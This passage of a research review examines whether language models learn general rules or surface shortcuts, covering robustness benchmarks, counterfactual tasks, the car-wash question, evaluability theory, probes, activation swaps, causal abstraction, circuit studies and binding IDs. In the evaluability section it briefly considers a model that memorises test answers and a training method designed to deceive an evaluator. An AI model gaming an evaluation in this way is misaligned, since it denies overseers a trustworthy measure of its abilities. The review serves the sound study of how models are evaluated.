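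A more basic test changes how a question is written without changing its content. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to the questions of popular benchmarks. In a check of samples, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, word-level changes such as typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Adding characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point, but Llama 3.1-8B's by 21.6. Paraphrases hardly affected most models, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Each of these losses is for the most damaging change of its kind, so typical losses are smaller. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

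Such changes can affect comparisons between models. A single one altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in each model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance across wordings of the same question

Differences between wordings of the same question made up about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. This share includes some chance variation, because the researchers ran each test only once. A model can also have a large share and still make few errors. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly however they are worded, and the other ten correctly in half of the wordings, its accuracy is 95%, but wording accounts for 53% of the variance.

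Brittlebench shows that models are sensitive to features that have no bearing on the answer, but it doesn't show which part of the computation causes this sensitivity. A typo changes the tokens that the model receives, so it may prevent the model from identifying the question. The model would then fail whether it had learned a sound method or a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate overall when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but three kinds of word-level change still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without the reasoning.

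### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 14 and 25, one adds 4 and 5 to get nine, writes 0, carries 1 and gets 40. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned to add and carry in a general way should be able to make this change, while one that has learned only base-10 addition would answer 39.

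In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven pairs of tasks, each made up of a standard task and an altered version, which they call a counterfactual task. The altered versions included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. All four models did substantially worse on the counterfactual tasks, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

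A model might fail such a task because it ignored the unusual instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers 20 after 18 is using base 9, at least for counting. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks, so misreading the instruction can't explain most of its failures.

Frequency in the training data explains some of the pattern. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the changes to map directions, swapping north and south usually hurt performance least, possibly because some plotting programs draw the vertical axis upside down. GPT-4 similarly does better on shift ciphers that use the common shift of 13. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap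 between base 10 and the other bases but didn't close it.

The altered task may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Finding a note in a melody in an unusual key may require an additional step, if a model first recalls the note in the original key. Wu and colleagues also found that, as the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised their sums one by one. It could instead have learned a procedure that works reliably only in base 10, which would produce the same pattern. That would still be a failure to transfer, but it would not mean that GPT-4 was reciting stored answers.

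These models are now old, but smaller models from 2025 have the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. When problems introduced a rule that contradicted familiar facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36% for the smaller one. In their written reasoning, the models tended to go back to the familiar rule. Both are far smaller than the leading models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

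### Cues that compete with knowledge

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the correct answer, driving, is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model that always recommends driving would also give it. They suggest also asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. In that case, a model that considers whether the car is needed should recommend walking.

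Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs. They call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint, but it is a fact about the situation and not an internal regularity of the model. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a couch is too heavy to carry. Human raters confirmed that each edit reversed the better choice. If p₁ is how often a model chooses the action that meets the requirement when it applies, and p₀ is how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is absent, then

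selectivity = p₁ − p₀

A model that always makes the same choice has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect model has a selectivity of 1. Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, including these four:

| | Requirement applies (p₁) | Requirement absent (p₀) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
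| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs entered the test. Claude Opus 4.6 always met a requirement that applied, but ranked only fourth in selectivity because it often acted on requirements that were absent. The hardest questions were still those like the original, where some object had to be at the destination. Their average p₁ was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for other kinds of requirement. On average, models recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

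Paired questions also change how well attempted remedies appear to work. Li and colleagues tested three added instructions, such as listing the conditions for reaching the goal, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. In a separate counterfactual check, models were told to imagine that an important resource was missing. This hardly changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the requirement applied, but made the model act on absent requirements 31 percentage points more often.

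To see how distance and the requirement combine, the researchers measured the answers of seven open models at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. They compared the car wash with a trip for coffee, where only the distance matters. If a model simply ruled out walking whenever the car had to be there, it would favour driving to the car wash equally at every distance. None of the seven did. Each model's score for the car wash fell with distance, as it did for coffee, and was lower by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right, but largely because it had little preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

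These results suggest that the models weigh the requirement against the distance instead of treating the requirement as decisive. The similar shapes of the curves are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be correlated. The falling car-wash curve is more informative. But the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, so the result may not hold when they can reason first.

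It is also unclear whether a model that recommends walking lacks the relevant fact or has it and fails to use it. To separate these possibilities, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare two things, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and also to give the figure for each, such as each river's length. Their study, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, was presented at the language-technology conference EACL in March 2026 and covered ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities. Comparing the figures the models gave would have produced more accurate answers than the models' own comparisons, so many errors did not come from missing knowledge.

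Lehmann and colleagues examined three surface cues: which item came first, which was more popular online, and which had a name more closely associated with words such as "longest". They selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. Order mattered most, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Popularity raised accuracy by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25 when it pointed to the right item, and word association raised it slightly less. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula using only the surface cues predicted their choices better than their own numbers did.

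Models with 32 billion parameters followed their own numbers more often when those numbers were accurate, varied little between prompts and were far apart. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed no such pattern, which explains why some of them made worse comparisons than larger models even though their numbers were more accurate. Lehmann and colleagues infer that larger models use numbers when they are reliable and cues when they are not.

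The data would also fit a single process that adds up all the evidence, as the car-wash scores seem to. A large difference in length would then outweigh the cues, and a small or uncertain one would not, without the model choosing a strategy. Even when an answer agrees with the model's numbers, that doesn't prove the model retrieved them to make the comparison. Asking Qwen3 models to reason first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but in some of the reasoning, the model settled on an answer before producing any numbers.

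### New environments and open problems

The tests described so far alter tasks that are common in training text. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player must find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test came out, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

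By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. The scores under 1% in March therefore did not reflect a lasting limit of language models. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored almost 30 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, so its failures on the standard setup were not evidence that it lacked the necessary abilities.

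The strongest evidence against simple recall comes from mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the usual method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The system could not have recalled this answer because nobody knew it, and if it had favoured the answer its training text made most probable, it would have favoured 2.

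Success on such a problem does not carry over to all research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

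One possible reason for the contrast is that a proof can be checked, so a system can try many approaches and keep one that works, even if most of its ideas are poor. An open-ended report cannot be checked this way, so a model that misjudges its own work will not detect when it should try again. Reusing existing ideas is not the same as using a shortcut, as this report defines the term, because an old idea may be exactly right for a new problem. The proof about matrices may well combine known techniques.

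### What success and failure can show

A model that correctly answers a new problem can't have recalled the answer, but it may have recalled the method. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model used one general procedure or many heuristics. When a system makes many attempts and checks them, its success also depends on the search and the checker. The proof about matrix multiplication shows that the whole system can go beyond its training text, but it doesn't show what the model computes in any single run.

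Failure is just as ambiguous, but researchers can narrow down its causes. Wu and colleagues used the comprehension check to test whether models had misread the instructions. Długosz and colleagues had a computer do the arithmetic to separate calculation from the rest of the problem, and Lehmann and colleagues asked for the relevant facts separately. Each test rules out one explanation but leaves others. For example, a model that passes the comprehension check may still lack practice in base 9, and a model that can state a river's length when asked may fail to retrieve it when it has to compare lengths.

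It is also hard to show that a problem is out-of-distribution when developers don't disclose their training data. Wu and colleagues could not determine how often base 9 appeared in GPT-4's training data. The car-wash question had been circulating for five months when Li and colleagues ran their main test, so some models may have trained on discussions of it. Their paired design partly guards against this, since a model that repeated a memorised "drive" would get the gift-card question wrong. Developers could also train models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 after its release. Invented items, such as the nouns in Studdiford and Misra's study of agreement, are certain to be new, but the tasks that use them may be familiar.

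Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what a test can establish if its questions may have been in the training data. A model that has mastered a subject and one that has memorised the test answers but guesses on everything else would give the same answers on the test, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Talwar proves that, without further access to the model, accurate evaluation is possible only when a limited number of distinct inputs account for most of the cases of interest. The test can then include most of those inputs, so it no longer matters whether the model memorised them.

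Talwar calls a distribution amenable if the chance a_t that an input falls outside the t most common inputs can be brought as close to zero as desired by making t large enough. In a collection of Reddit posts, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, the top 10,000 for nearly 93% and the top 100,000 for nearly 99%. For these values of t, a_t is therefore about 0.25, 0.07 and 0.01, so a moderate number of words could test a system that reads English words aloud.

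Whole prompts repeat much less often than words. Talwar notes that more than 30% of real prompts to ChatGPT fall into one of 66 kinds of task, which suggests that evaluators might group similar prompts. But grouping would work only if success on one prompt predicted success on the others in its group, and that depends on whether models learn constraints or shortcuts. For example, "walk or drive to the car wash" is the same kind of task whether the purpose is a wash or a gift card, but a model relying on a shortcut could get one right and the other wrong.

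The negative result covers any training method, including one designed to deceive the evaluator, so it does not show that ordinary benchmark scores are worthless. Talwar also shows that evaluators can sometimes do better by asking the model new questions, even without knowing the answers. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). An evaluator can ask for f(x), f(r) and f(x + r) and check whether the third answer equals the sum of the first two. A model that had memorised only scattered answers would usually fail this check. Comparison with some known answers would catch a model whose answers were wrong but consistent with one another.

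This approach requires a known relationship between the correct answers, which is available in arithmetic but seldom in practical advice. It gives evidence about how widely a model's answers are correct, but a sufficiently broad collection of heuristics could pass the same checks as a general algorithm.

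## Can looking inside a model show which mechanism it uses?

Two programs can give the same answer to every question and still work differently. For true-or-false statements a, b and c, one program might compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" and another "b and (a or c)". These are logically equivalent, so no behavioural test can tell the programs apart. They differ only in their intermediate results, such as "a or c", which only the second program computes. Finding such a difference in a language model requires looking at its activations.

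### Information that is present but unused

A probe is the simplest way to look inside a model. But the model may not use the information that the probe finds in its activations, and may not even have computed that information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The AI equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds a mechanism in such a network, its findings in a trained network are suspect.

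The paper trained probes on BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. In every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. The paper then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01, but no layer of the real BERT was significantly better than the random copies. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can itself learn which words go with good reviews.

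Other properties gave clearer results. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. The paper also tested whether probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This test kept the model's embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token) and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did significantly better by the end. So training added some geographic information to the later layers, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings.

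None of these controls shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. BERT apparently had the grammatical information it needed for HANS but still answered by word overlap, so a successful probe for subjects and objects would have given the wrong impression of how BERT solved the task.

### Swapping activations between sentences

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information in certain activations. Researchers change those activations and observe the output. A capable model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One hypothesis is that some activations record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and that later layers use this to choose the other person.

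To test the hypothesis, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, called the source, and saves the activations. The source is "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The giver, Anna, is named first, so the correct answer is the second name, Tom. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, called the base, and at a chosen layer replaces the suspected part of the base's activations with the same part from the source. The remaining layers run as usual.

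If the part records the giver's place in the order, the model should now behave as if the first person mentioned were giving the drink and answer "John", the second name in the base prompt. If the part instead stores the answer itself, the model should answer "Tom", a name that does not occur in the base prompt. If the answer is still "Mary", the part has too little influence to change it. The source needs different names because, with "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the source, both hypotheses would predict "John".

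Information seldom occupies a few activations of its own. More often, it is spread over many of them as a direction, a weighted combination of their values. Researchers can swap only what lies along certain directions:

new = (I − QᵀQ)·base + QᵀQ·source

Here base and source are the two lists of activations. The rows of the matrix Q are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The first term removes the part of the base that lies along the chosen directions, and the second term adds the part of the source that lies along them.

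Suppose there are only two activations, with base = (2, 1) and source = (1, 8). If Q = (1, 0), the formula takes the first number from the source and the second from the base, which gives (1, 1). If Q = (0.6, 0.8), then

new = (0.8, −0.6) + (4.2, 5.6) = (5, 5)

Both numbers have changed, but only along one direction. The combination 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second was 2 in the base and is now 7, as in the source. The perpendicular combination, 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second, is still 1.

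Researchers summarise many such swaps with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = test swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts / all test swaps

If the hypothesis predicts "John" in 100 swaps and the model outputs "John" in 94 of them, IIA is 0.94. When the model can choose only between the two names in the prompt, guessing gives 0.5.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

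Successful swaps support a claim about one intermediate result. Causal abstraction is the larger claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate results, such that changing a result in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same answer. The algorithm for Mary and John has one intermediate result, the order of the names, while the program "b and (a or c)" has two, b and "a or c".

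Researchers usually don't know which directions carry a result, so they search for them. In distributed alignment search, they fix the number of directions and train the map until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure IIA on held-out swaps. The search fits a map to the hypothesis, so its success depends partly on which maps it allows.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested the method on small networks with known algorithms. They trained one network to store the intermediate results of "(a and b) or (b and c)" in its second layer, and another to store those of "b and (a or c)". They then tried to match each network to both programs using linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations before the swap. Each network's own program fitted perfectly in that layer, while the other program reached an IIA of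 about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Linear maps therefore detected a difference that no behavioural test could, because the two programs always give the same output.

When Sutter and colleagues allowed non-linear maps, which can bend and fold the space of activations, the difference almost disappeared. Both programs now perfectly fitted the network that used "b and (a or c)".

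### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If there is no limit on how complicated the map may be, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
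- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains much of the result. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate result itself. After a swap, it can output activations that make the network give the required answer. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

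In their experiments, the researchers found such maps even for networks that can't do the task. They gave Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters random weights and trained non-linear maps on a million swaps between sentences like the one about Mary and John. IIA reached 100% at every size. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they don't meet its last assumption. But the result is more troubling than the theorem, because a network that has learned nothing cannot be tracking who gave the drink, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

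One response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training, before the model had begun to learn the task.

Linear maps alone may miss information that a model stores in a non-linear form. In another small network, the fit of a plausible algorithm fell in the third layer under linear maps but stayed near perfect under non-linear ones. The third layer might still have held the information in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map might have computed that information itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes scored above the model's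 own accuracy, which suggests that they too can do part of the task.

A second response is to run the same search on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for all methods of this kind. This would have exposed the 100% result at once. The paper rightly calls this a low bar. If a trained network beats random ones, training has produced something relevant, but two rival algorithms might both pass the test. Other controls are narrower. For example, comparison with a half-trained model shows whether a match appears before the ability it is supposed to explain.

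Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, the non-linear map failed on the version of Pythia-410M with random weights, so its earlier success there had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

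Testing on new inputs reveals when a map has memorised names, but not when it has learned to compute "a or c" itself. The logic networks took lists of random numbers as input, so practically every test input was new, yet non-linear maps still matched the networks to the wrong program. Only the restriction to linear maps separated the two programs in those experiments.

### Several explanations for one network

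Circuit studies instead look for the components and connections in a model that are enough to do the task. They don't need a trained map to interpret the model, but their evidence can still fit several explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network whose behavior can be explained by more than one circuit. The network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. A circuit with only A, only B, or both nodes reproduces this perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

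More interventions help. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The network had a definite mechanism, but researchers had tried too few interventions to identify it. Large models are harder because researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. When they disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate.

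Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show the extent of this in real language models. In their main task, the model has to copy a target word from the prompt, which contains five unrelated words, the target, ten other words, and then the first five again. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed condition. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in total. The extraction method goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output.

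The circuits looked specialised, in that those for rare and common words shared fewer connections than circuits for the same frequency band. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within a band. Only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same band.

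To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own, whereas connections that did something specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' performance. In those larger models, swapping activations between bands also changed the answer as predicted at least 94% of the time.

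Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable routes through one computation. Their conclusion holds better for what the circuits share than for each circuit on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that the circuits for rarer words are larger.

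A study that finds no difference needs evidence that its method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They first disabled components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Their method detected this difference in both structure and function. They also repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, with an attractor in every sentence, and again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred broadly.

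The circuits in this study show which component passes information to which, but not at which word in the sentence this happens. A model that matches the verb to its subject could therefore have the same circuit as one that matches the verb to the nearest noun. The study can show that a model treats common and rare nouns alike, but not which noun determines the verb's form.

The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

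### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite problem. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(disabled)) / (m(full model) − m(disabled))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. Suppose the full model scores 5, the model with the circuit disabled scores −1, and the circuit alone scores 3.8. Faithfulness is then 4.8/6, or 0.8, a level that researchers commonly accept. A negative value means the circuit does worse than the disabled model.

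They first deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, the task of recalling which of several objects the prompt had placed in a particular box. In Llama-3.1-8B, each circuit consisted of the 5% of connections that contributed most.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

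The circuits for the separate tasks hardly worked on each other's prompts, but the search on the mixture returned one circuit that was faithful to both. This circuit mostly combined connections from the two separate circuits and was not a common mechanism. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task could not have detected this from the faithfulness score.

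The same thing may happen within what people regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. The two variants' circuits both remained faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

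These totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs for copying repeated sequences, by contrast, transferred both ways. The 86 one-way pairs are also ambiguous, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed both ways as their strongest evidence. Their allowance for chance variation in the test prompts doesn't cover differences between repeated extractions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found those differences to be large, though harmless in their copying task.

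One study found a single mechanism behind many circuits, and the other found several mechanisms within one circuit. Both findings can be true because the studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which makes no difference to how a model should copy them. Rai and colleagues changed sentence structure and complexity, which might well require different processing. A circuit is also only a list of connections, so different circuits can support the same computation, and one circuit can contain the parts of two computations.

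Finding different circuits, or only one faithful circuit, is therefore not enough to establish how many mechanisms a model uses. Measuring how much circuits overlap is not enough either. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for different bands did the same work with an average overlap of 0.37, while the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction in the other study had a median overlap of 0.45. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the models and search methods differed, but they suggest that a threshold above which circuits count as the same is unlikely to exist. To check whether two circuits did the same work, both studies had to run each circuit on the other circuit's inputs.

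Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts that seem to rely on similar connections before searching for circuits. In the seven clearest cases, this largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

### What a test for a constraint or a shortcut needs

Many studies of model internals show where a model processes something but not whether its method would transfer. To show whether it would, an intervention has to change the feature that makes the answer correct separately from the cue a shortcut would use. A test of subject-verb agreement could start with the prompt "The key to the cabinets", where the correct verb is "is" but a shortcut based on the nearest noun would give "are".

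| Source prompt | Effect if the swapped part carries the subject's number | Effect if it carries the nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinets" | Shifts towards "are" | None |
| "The key to the cabinet" | None | Shifts towards "is" |

Experiments should measure the change in the verb's probability as well as the final answer. Attractors make the wrong verb more probable even in models that choose the right one, and IIA would miss this influence because it is based only on the final answer. A model may well represent the number of both the subject and the nearest noun, so finding a component that responds to the nearest noun is not enough to show a shortcut. The component must also influence the verb when the two nouns differ in number.

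A part that passes both rows of the table might still carry the grammatical number of the first noun, which is also the subject in these prompts. The prompt "Behind the cabinets, the key" would separate the two, because its first noun is "cabinets" and its subject is "key". Each set of prompts rules out only the cues it varies, so evidence for a constraint has to cover several sentence structures and come from the same directions in each. A researcher who searches for new directions for every structure might find a different mechanism in each and mistake them for one.

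The researcher should therefore choose the directions using some nouns and structures, then test them unchanged on others. The same search should fail on a network with random weights, as should a search for a rival rule in the trained network. If the claim is about a circuit, the researcher also needs to extract the circuit several times and test each version on the inputs used to extract the others, with only that version's connections intact. If the explanation passes these tests, the researcher can test it further by using it to help predict the model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

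## What reusable structure has been found inside language models?

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others that rearrange its parts, a property they called systematicity. A traditional symbolic program has this property by design, because the same rule puts names into the places before and after "loves". *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains that the design of a standard neural network does not guarantee systematicity, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore objected to neural networks as models of the mind. BERT's errors on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object show that their worry was reasonable.

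Correct answers alone may not show whether a system combines parts. Russin and colleagues describe the philosopher Gareth Evans's toy language, in which ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. A speaker could learn the 20 words and a rule for combining them, or learn the meaning of each sentence separately. Evans proposed testing this by introducing a new name in one sentence, since a speaker who combines parts will then understand that name with the other nine predicates. Researchers can also look for the parts inside the speaker, which is impractical with people but possible with language models.

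An internal counterpart of systematicity would be a compositional mechanism, which must both reuse parts and compose them. If a model reuses parts, its activations for "John" would share something whether John loves or is loved. If it composes them, swapping only the information about who loves whom would turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". A model can reuse a part without composing it, since the part may appear in many contexts and only trigger the same response in each.

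### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Suppose that in a text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. This is entity binding, the same problem as recalling which object is in which box. The pairing is new, so the model can't have stored it in its weights during training and must represent it in its activations.

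Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching tags, called binding IDs, to the two members of a pair:

activations at "Bob" ≈ [Bob] + [name tag 2]

activations at "Thailand" ≈ [Thailand] + [country tag 2]

Each term in brackets is a list of numbers. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. If this is right, it should be possible to change the tags without changing the people or the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the two countries' tags in LLaMA-30B. The model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags, so that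 they matched again, restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

They also tested whether tags from one task work in another. In texts with three people and three countries, they removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and inserted tags from other tasks.

| Source of the inserted tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
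| A version that lists all the names before any countries | 0.87 |
| A task about fruits | 0.80 |
| A task about coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| A task with biographies | 0.47 |
| Random tags | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.33, so the tags from biographies helped only a little. The attributes in that task are several tokens long, unlike those in the other tasks. The results are evidence of reuse and composition, because the same tags work with different contents and the answer depends on content and tag together. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and the interventions worked better in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model used a different method.

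The tags may simply encode the order of the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a part of the activations that records the order in which items appear, and changing it changed which items the model bound together. Feng and Steinhardt, however, had found that moving the activations to different positions in the text had little effect. Both results make sense if the model tags each item by order when first reading it, and the tag then stays with that item's activations.

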